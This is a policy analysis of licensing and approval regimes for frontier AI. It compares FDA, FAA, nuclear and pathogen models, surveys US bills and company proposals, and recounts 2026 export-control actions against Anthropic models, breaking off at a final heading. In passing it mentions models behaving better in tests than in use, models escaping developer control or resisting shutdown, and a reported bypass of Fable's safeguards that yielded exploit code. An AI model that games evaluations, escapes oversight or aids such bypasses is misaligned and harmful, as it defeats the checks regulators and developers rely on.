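The most careful study of premises 3 to 5 is Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which takes as its model drug regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rather than aviation. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the agency's drug regulation. Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for any rule that bars a firm from releasing a product, or taking some other step, until a regulator has seen the results of required tests and agreed.

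In their account, the tests and the veto strengthen each other. Firms need the regulator's consent, so they follow its instructions about testing, and they test more than they otherwise would because it usually wants stronger evidence than they do. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it will soon apply again and has good reason not to mislead the regulator. An airliner's type certificate fits this definition, but the producer's licence in *The Coming Wave* does not.

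Carpenter and Ezell then list what makes approval workable for drugs, and find that frontier AI lacks much of it.

An AI model is harder to define as a licensed product than a drug, which is a particular molecule. After approval, a developer or customer can train the model a little further or connect it to other software, and either step can give it new abilities. The authority would have to decide when it had become a new model. Such changes also weaken the evidence gathered from use. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so evidence about its effects accumulates, but an incident with one version of a model may reveal little about another. Aviation has a milder form of this problem, as the 737 MAX's amended certificate showed.

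A licensing scheme for AI would have to choose who needs approval, because the company that deploys a model may not be the one that built it. The deploying company may change the safeguards yet lack the skill, money or inside information to test the result. Approval at release may also come too late, because a thief could copy an unreleased model and run it, while a rejected drug poses little risk in storage.

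Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they can measure how often in large trials. People can name some possible AI disasters but can't estimate their probability, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also learn to behave better in tests than in use.

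Nobody watches AI developers as closely as American agencies watch banks, for which they employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. Even drug oversight has large gaps. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of them.

A developer might avoid licensing by training a model secretly or moving to a country with weaker rules. Regulators of AI have one advantage, which is that a large training run needs a data centre, and the company supplying the computing power can notice it. This works only while powerful models remain too expensive for all but a few organisations to build.

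Carpenter and Ezell think the two greatest obstacles to approval are enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk, and that the second is probably more important. They suggest starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, which could produce the definitions and measurements that approval needs. Drug regulation grew this way. In 1906 Congress let the government act against drugs already on sale, in 1938 it required proof of safety before sale, and in 1962 it also required proof that the drug works. Carpenter (2024) adds in a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make it less risky to try them early.

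A serious drawback of learning by stages, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the lessons may come from disasters. The 1938 law followed a poisoning that killed more than a hundred people, according to *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry. An engineered epidemic would be far more destructive, so learning by stages is weakest against the harms that premises 1 and 2 are mainly about.

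### Where aircraft differ

The FAA can ground every aircraft of a faulty design, and building another one takes a factory. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers has even more control, because it can withdraw the model everywhere within minutes. Once somebody has published or stolen the model's file, though, no authority can withdraw the copies. Protection then has to come earlier, through security during development and a decision before release about whether to publish the file. Regulators could also withdraw a faulty DNA synthesizer, but a virus made with the help of one can copy itself and spread.

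Airliners also have a measured accident rate, based on many millions of flights. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and tests can't easily substitute for one. If each use of a system carried the same small, independent chance of disaster, testers would need about three million uses without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance was below one in a million. Real misuse is even harder to measure, because attackers search for a request that works and can then share it.

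The FAA licenses new rockets without a long flight record because they can launch over the sea, where a failure would do little harm. The nearest equivalent for AI is a test on isolated computers or a release to a few trusted users. Neither limits harm as reliably as launching over an empty ocean, since the model may escape the isolated computers or the users may lose control of the model file.

The comparison with aviation is weakest for deliberate misuse. Aircraft certification mainly tests whether an aircraft will fail when people use it as intended. The airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001 were airworthy, and the remedies were passenger screening and stronger cockpit doors. Similarly, an AI model that gives accurate instructions for a weapon is working well, as is a quantum computer that breaks a code or a synthesizer that makes a dangerous sequence without errors. A reliability test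 would not detect these dangers, so the licensing authority has to ask what the machine can do and who will have access to it. Rocket licensing is a slightly closer model than airliner certification, because officials also review the payload and the effect on national security.

### Drugs, nuclear materials and pathogens

Other licensing regimes already deal with some of these problems. Each would put the decision in a different place.

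| Model | What needs permission | What the applicant must show | Resulting design for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | The design, each aircraft and the airline | Dangerous failures will be extremely rare | Approval of each model before release, with power to withdraw it |
| Medicine | A product for a stated use | The benefits outweigh the harms | Separate approval for each important use |
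| Nuclear material | Possession and handling | The holder can guard and account for it | Permission before training, with inspection of data centres |
| Dangerous pathogen | The laboratory and the people with access | The laboratory can contain it | Security checks before anyone builds or tests a dangerous model |

The drug model depends on a stated use. The FDA and the company agree in advance on what a trial will measure, such as the size of a tumour, and the company bears the burden of proof. The AI Now Institute, which drew on a workshop of former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, concludes that this approach suits finished applications better than the general models they are built on. A regulator could test a program that reads X-rays, but nobody can list everything people will do with a general model. The institute suggests compulsory documentation for general models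 and supervision closer to that of banks, where regulators study how trouble could spread through the whole system.

A drug company must show that its drug works, whereas Boeing doesn't have to show that people benefit from flying. Modeling AI licensing on drug approval would therefore produce evidence about benefits, which premise 6 needs. The institute also credits the FDA with making companies find out how their own drugs behave, which partly answers Shavell's concern that officials know too little. But approving an AI system for a harmless use would not stop a customer from trying a harmful one, and AI has no profession that controls access the way doctors do for prescription drugs.

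Amodei prefers the FAA as a model for now, and proposes that outside testing be mandatory and that the government be able to block releases. He thinks the most powerful systems may one day be more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which threaten humanity as a whole, and may then need stricter rules, which he doesn't specify. His only example of the difference is biology, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

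Under nuclear-style licensing, a developer would need permission to train or hold a dangerous AI model, even if it never planned to release it. Common Dreams notes that when the United States opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it required a federal licence, and that rival states later accepted international inspection. But inspectors can't track a computer file the way they track uranium, by weighing it, because the file may have a copy elsewhere. The comparison works better for hardware, because a handful of factories make the most advanced chips and large training runs need huge data centres.

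Nuclear power also offers a model for liability rules to accompany a licence. Trout proposes that AI developers, like nuclear operators, be solely liable for catastrophes, whether or not they were careless, and be required to carry insurance up to a fixed limit. Victims would know whom to sue, but they or the state would still bear any harm above the limit.

Pathogens share the properties that make AI unlike aircraft. They copy themselves, a thief can use them as weapons, and laboratory escapes are too rare and too poorly recorded to give a reliable rate. American law forbids a laboratory to hold certain pathogens and toxins until the government has registered it and checked the people who will have access. This registration is in substance a licence, because the laboratory must wait for consent. Laboratories also use stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. Under similar rules,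 an AI developer would have to strengthen its security as its models became more capable, and before testing them for dangerous abilities.

Rules for containing dangerous pathogens offer little guidance once a product goes on sale, because laboratories don't sell those pathogens to the public. AI developers want millions of customers, so a licence for frontier AI would need to combine containment while the developer builds and tests a model with something like aircraft approval before release. Pathogen rules are also the natural starting point for DNA synthesis, though a rule about who may hold a virus does little by itself to stop someone from making one out of ordered DNA. The nuclear comparison is closer for quantum computers, because the machines are few, large and expensive, and the danger lies in what their owners choose to decrypt.

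## Proposals to license AI developers and models

American senators and AI companies have been proposing licences for AI developers since 2023, but Congress had enacted none by December 2026. The proposals have also become less like licences. The early ones would have made developers wait for permission, while most of those from 2026 would let developers release a model unless the government intervenes, and would rely on outside auditors to warn of problems.

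The proposals differ in who needs permission, when they need it, what evidence is required, who can refuse, and what happens if the authority doesn't act. An airliner can't carry passengers without a type certificate, however long the FAA takes to decide, but under several of the AI proposals a model can go on sale if the government doesn't respond.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a new agency that would license any AI work above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away from a company that ignored safety standards. Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies proposed safety standards and a duty to register and report. They thought governments might also need to license the release of frontier models,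 and perhaps their training.

That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Licence holders would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The licence would apply to the company, like the one in *The Coming Wave*.

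The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act focused on the model instead. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee the largest models and look for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the bill in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed.

Hawley and Blumenthal left the licensing requirement out of the bill they wrote in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Anyone developing a model above a threshold of training compute would have to take part and give the department whatever it requested, including code, training data and the model's parameters. Releasing a model without complying would be unlawful. The department's testers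 would try to break the model's safeguards as a determined attacker might, then give the developer a formal report.

But the bill sets no score that a model must reach, and it gives the department no express power to reject a model that does badly. The results would mainly inform a plan for permanent oversight, which the Energy Secretary would have about a year to propose to Congress. This resembles Carpenter and Ezell's advice to start with lighter rules and learn from them. It also has the same weakness, because a model with alarming results could be on sale while Congress debated the plan.

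Daniel Ho of Stanford University thinks testing before release is not enough. He wants the government to also collect reports of harm after release, to learn how the technology behaves in use. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says Hawley and Blumenthal's bill only partly meets this concern, through yearly updates to Congress.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

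Three years after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, his company, OpenAI, proposed a federal law without one. The main proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, must evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation (Khan, 2026).

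Fatima Faisal Khan, who studies AI policy at the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A developer would also have little reason to help CAISI finish on time. OpenAI's plan keeps the test but drops the need for consent, which Carpenter and Ezell saw as the reason drug companies test thoroughly. An unfavourable evaluation could still do some good, for example by embarrassing the company or helping victims sue it later.

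The blueprint also calls for yearly outside audits and for developers to be liable for severe harm. Khan criticizes the audits because they would check whether a company follows a safety framework that the company itself writes, and the liability rule because it is a single principle that Congress would have to turn into a workable standard. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", though several of its rules depend on the term. There is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better ones), and OpenAI would have CAISI develop one with the companies it measures.

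Khan worries most that the blueprint would override state laws on the same risks before the federal tests meant to replace them are ready. Congress could override the laws in a day, but the tests may take years to develop.

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, together with the essay in which Amodei recommends the FAA as a model. Under his plan, a qualified outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that showed unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism.

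Amodei did not ask for this sooner because, he argues, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them. In his view, a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported only disclosure rules at that stage. His timing depends on the fourth premise of the aviation argument, that someone can test for the danger beforehand. Khan's objections suggest that this premise is still doubtful for loss of control, one of Amodei's four areas.

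By November, Anthropic had shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the June framework covers only companies that develop very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The bill would make covered companies test their models and publish safety plans. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

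The power to block a model is much narrower than the comparison with the FAA suggests. The risk has to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Baker Botts' list of grounds for blocking does not include automated AI research, the fourth area in Amodei's essay. Even when a risk qualifies, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

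Anthropic's draft bill would not require developers to get approval for an ordinary release. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a judge that the danger was real and near. If an evaluator suspected that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but the tests were inconclusive and the department couldn't persuade the judge, the model would go on sale. The FAA, by contrast, would withhold an airliner's certificate until the manufacturer resolved similar doubts. Involving a judge does protect companies from arbitrary officials, which was one of Amodei's aims. Baker Botts describes the text as an early draft.

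### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed auditors

The bill that has attracted the most attention in the House would license auditors rather than AI developers. It began as a discussion draft of June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Every developer that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire an "independent verification organization" to examine it twice a year. CAISI would license these organisations.

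To get a licence, an auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that included its benchmarks and methods. CAISI could grant the licence only if it found every part of the plan adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. It would have to revoke the licence if models that the auditor had verified turned out not to meet that standard. The draft defines catastrophic risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This test is closer to the one for medicines than to the one for airliners, and it would require auditors to weigh two quantities that nobody can yet measure well.

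Licensing auditors addresses a real problem. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI discusses an Illinois law that requires audits but sets few requirements for who may perform them. Because developers choose and pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble. Disclosure rules without supervision have a similar weakness. Bullock says xAI complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms. A federal agency with the power to set minimum standards could demand more from both auditors and developers.

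But Bullock also found the draft unclear about what would happen after a bad audit. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but a developer that hired one and provided the records might be free to ignore the auditor's advice. The draft did not make release depend on an auditor's findings. Boeing's employees had a stronger formal role in approving the 737 MAX, because the FAA could not issue a certificate without findings that the design met its rules.

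Obernolte and Trahan fixed part of this in a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July. A commentary on the forum GreaterWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, describes it as the core of the June draft without the sections on jobs, cybersecurity and research, and credits the sponsors with seven weeks of real revision. It has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

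- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. They must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks no later than the day of release, and report critical safety incidents. These include theft of the model and loss of control.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. They must register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it.
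- **Very large frontier developers** have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also hire a licensed auditor to assess continuously whether their precautions are good enough.

Developers in every tier can proceed without waiting for consent, so in the terms used here their first duties amount to registration and reporting. A developer in the lower two tiers could publish its risk assessment and release the model on the same day. Only the very large developers would have a licensed auditor inside the company who might notice a danger earlier. The tiers spare small companies the expense of an auditor, but a company that spent $9 billion on AI in three years could build a very dangerous model without one.

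The main addition is a power for the Commerce Secretary to halt or restrict a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's release, internal use and further development. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. A provisional order followed by one final order could hold a model back for 135 days.

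This power is roughly like the FAA's power to ground an aircraft, except that the model would not first need the equivalent of a type certificate. For an open-weight model, the Secretary would have to learn of the danger and issue the order before the company released the weights, because others would then have copies.

The FRONTIER Act's casualty and damage thresholds are much the same as those in Anthropic's draft. But the Act lets the government issue an order first and defend it afterwards, at an expedited hearing and then in court, while under Anthropic's draft the government must persuade a judge before the model has to stop. The difference could matter a great deal during a cyberattack, which might be over before a week of legal argument ended.

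Both texts would also make the emergency order the only way for any part of the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock argues that Congress needed to create a proper procedure after the Commerce Department used export controls to force a model off the market in June 2026 without giving the company a hearing.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

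Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the opposite approach. When they announced their bill on 3 September 2026, Sanders's office called it forthcoming, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that how much support the bill would get was unclear. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says they introduced it in both houses later that month.

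*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, according to the sponsors' summary. It would also halt other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and procedures for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown.

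This bill comes closest to approval regulation of the American proposals from 2026, and it also covers development, as a nuclear-style licence would. Because the pause would continue if the agency did nothing, a developer in a hurry would want Congress to fund the agency generously and fill its posts quickly, though it would also have every reason to lobby for easy rules. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the same developer gains if the evaluator is slow and short of staff.

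The ban's definition would make it difficult to apply. One part covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Existing chatbots already do many mental tasks better than most people, so a strict court might find some of them illegal. Crowell & Moring list other criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research. Amodei says that models already write most of the code at major AI companies, which arguably meets that criterion. The sponsors presumably mean something far beyond present systems, but a ban needs a sharper boundary than a reporting duty does, because a company that misjudges it commits a crime instead of just losing time on an unnecessary report.

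Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, is planning a related bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement and create an independent safety agency.

### China and the European Union

China already has something close to approval, although officially it is a filing. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, officials examine the service and the company waits for them to accept the filing. They had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. The rule does not cover a model that a company develops or uses without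 offering it to the Chinese public, even if the model is dangerous.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets pass marks. The assessor puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. None of the American bills has a comparable figure. China could set these figures because its standard mainly tests for things an official can judge by reading the answers, such as political content the state forbids, discrimination, and false information. It takes much more work to establish whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would escape its developer's control.

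The European Union regulates the same models as the American proposals would, but does not require developers to get permission before releasing them. Its AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training compute passes a threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

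European officials therefore have no equivalent of the type certificate, but they have something like the FAA's power to ground a fleet. Their power is broader than the one in the FRONTIER Act because it does not depend on an imminent catastrophe, but the Commission's slower procedures could make it less useful in an emergency.

| Proposal or law | Who is covered | At what moment | On what evidence | Who can refuse or stop it |
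|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models | Before the company gets its licence | Testing, risk management, audits | An independent licensing body |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Developers above a compute threshold | Before release | Energy Department tests | Nobody on the test results alone, but taking part is compulsory |
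| OpenAI's blueprint, 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | Before release | CAISI's evaluation | Nobody |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | The largest developers | When a catastrophe looks near | Reviews by registered evaluators | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Developers above a compute threshold, in three tiers | When a catastrophe looks imminent, even during development | Auditors' findings, incident reports | The Commerce Secretary, for a limited time |
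| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | All developers of advanced AI | Before development resumes | Reviews under rules not yet written | A new federal agency |
| China's filing rule, 2023 | Providers of influential public services | Before public launch | Security assessment with pass marks | The Cyberspace Administration |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | After release | The developer's evaluations, incident reports | The European Commission |

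### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is the FRONTIER Act's referral to committee on 23 July. The bill had gained 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Like every other pending bill, it lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Someone will have to introduce it again in the next Congress, which Democrats will control after winning both houses in the November 2026 elections.

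The bill may return in a different form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, require more incident reports, and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The July text would stop states from imposing new disclosure, auditing or incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk, and Obernolte has wanted a single national standard from the start. The sponsors may therefore disagree more about how far to override state law than about how strictly to control AI.

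Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Four days later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlighted its plan for federal testing.

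Other members of Congress have proposed narrower measures. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, wants companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, wants the government's standards institute to lead model testing. In November, House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline that may be the document titled *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*.

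Few of these people are asking for a licence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, lists the leading ideas as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports, disclosure and a "kill switch", and finds no consensus on which will reach a final bill. Advocacy groups have mostly asked for similar measures. In a coalition letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations called for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. Such standards could later become the basis of a licence, but the organisations did not ask for one in the letter.

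Any bill will need Republican votes. Lau and colleagues put the new Senate at 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, four Republicans would have to join them to end a filibuster. Eleven would have to join them to override a veto by President Trump, who has resisted rules that might slow the industry. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, told reporters he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

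## How the United States came to approve AI releases in 2026

While Congress debated these bills, the executive branch began to decide when companies could release frontier models. In the summer of 2026 it forced two Anthropic models off the market, persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own, and wrote a review procedure that it did not publish. No statute required AI developers to get approval to release a model, and President Trump had just signed an order disclaiming any such requirement.

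### The executive order of 2 June

The administration was reacting to Mythos, a new model that Anthropic announced in April and described as exceptionally good at attacking computer systems. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump was less keen, and cancelled a signing event for the order planned for 21 May because he disliked the text. PBS reported that he told journalists he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a later version without ceremony on 2 June.

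Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computers and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying, would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

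The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait much longer. The order contains no procedure for cases where officials find something alarming in that time. It also leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, which most of the bills in Congress cover.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

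### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It could lawfully have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

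The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's position as described by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said that the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter contained no specific details of the concern, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the flaws were minor and already known.

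Anthropic later reported that three other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. If the results are right, the order deprived attackers of very little, because they could switch to Kimi, which is made by a Chinese company.

The administration defended the decision at a House hearing in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told members that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre, when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis.

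*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the stated fear was misuse of the models by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. There were also reports that a China-linked group might use the bypass to reach Mythos, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cautions that they rest on anonymous sources. None of these statements explained what the bypass would let an attacker do that older models would not.

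On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos, the less protected model, for certain trusted partners, while Fable stayed offline. That order makes some sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the models, since Fable was open to anyone. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on procedures for future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests.

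### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls normally stop a company from sending goods or know-how to particular buyers abroad. Kessler's bureau can privately notify a company by letter that it now needs a licence for a certain export. Such an "is-informed" letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has regularly used these letters to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from specific customers in China, but never to cut off all foreigners.

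The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under the act also lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. To rely on these grounds, the department would need to show that an AI model is a controlled technology, that using one over the internet is an export, and that a threat from a few countries justifies a worldwide rule. Lawyers have questioned each of these points.

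The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified that item. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the law would most naturally cover the file of model parameters. But that file stays on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks Fable a question, so controlling it would have affected the company's foreign engineers but almost none of its customers.

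The department's weakest claim is probably that access is an export. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees only answers, not the parameters or code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. The bureau itself concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

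The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay answers that, for ordinary software, the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States covers only source code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct that code from the finished program.

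Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models rather than particular answers.

The letter's worldwide reach is also hard to justify, since the regulation concerns military intelligence in named countries and the letter applied to Canadians as much as to Russians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Courts often decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force, so the department may be able to use the same legal theory again without having defended it in court.

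### OpenAI's staged release

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributed the request to security concerns and said it was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and opened the model to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

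The restriction covered all three versions of GPT-5.6. Sol was the most powerful, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Terra as about as good as the existing GPT-5.5 at half the price, and Luna as the cheapest. A rule with a clear capability threshold might have let OpenAI sell Terra and Luna immediately, although general performance does not reliably indicate hacking skill.

OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

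OpenAI could have refused, because it had received a request, not an order. But it had just seen Anthropic lose its two newest models after, according to Sacks, turning down a similar request. When the executive order came out, Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, had argued that its voluntary programme was really compulsory approval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right.

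Adam Conner, a critic from the left, reached much the same view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. Kessler came close to confirming this at the July hearing. When a member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

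### The unpublished framework

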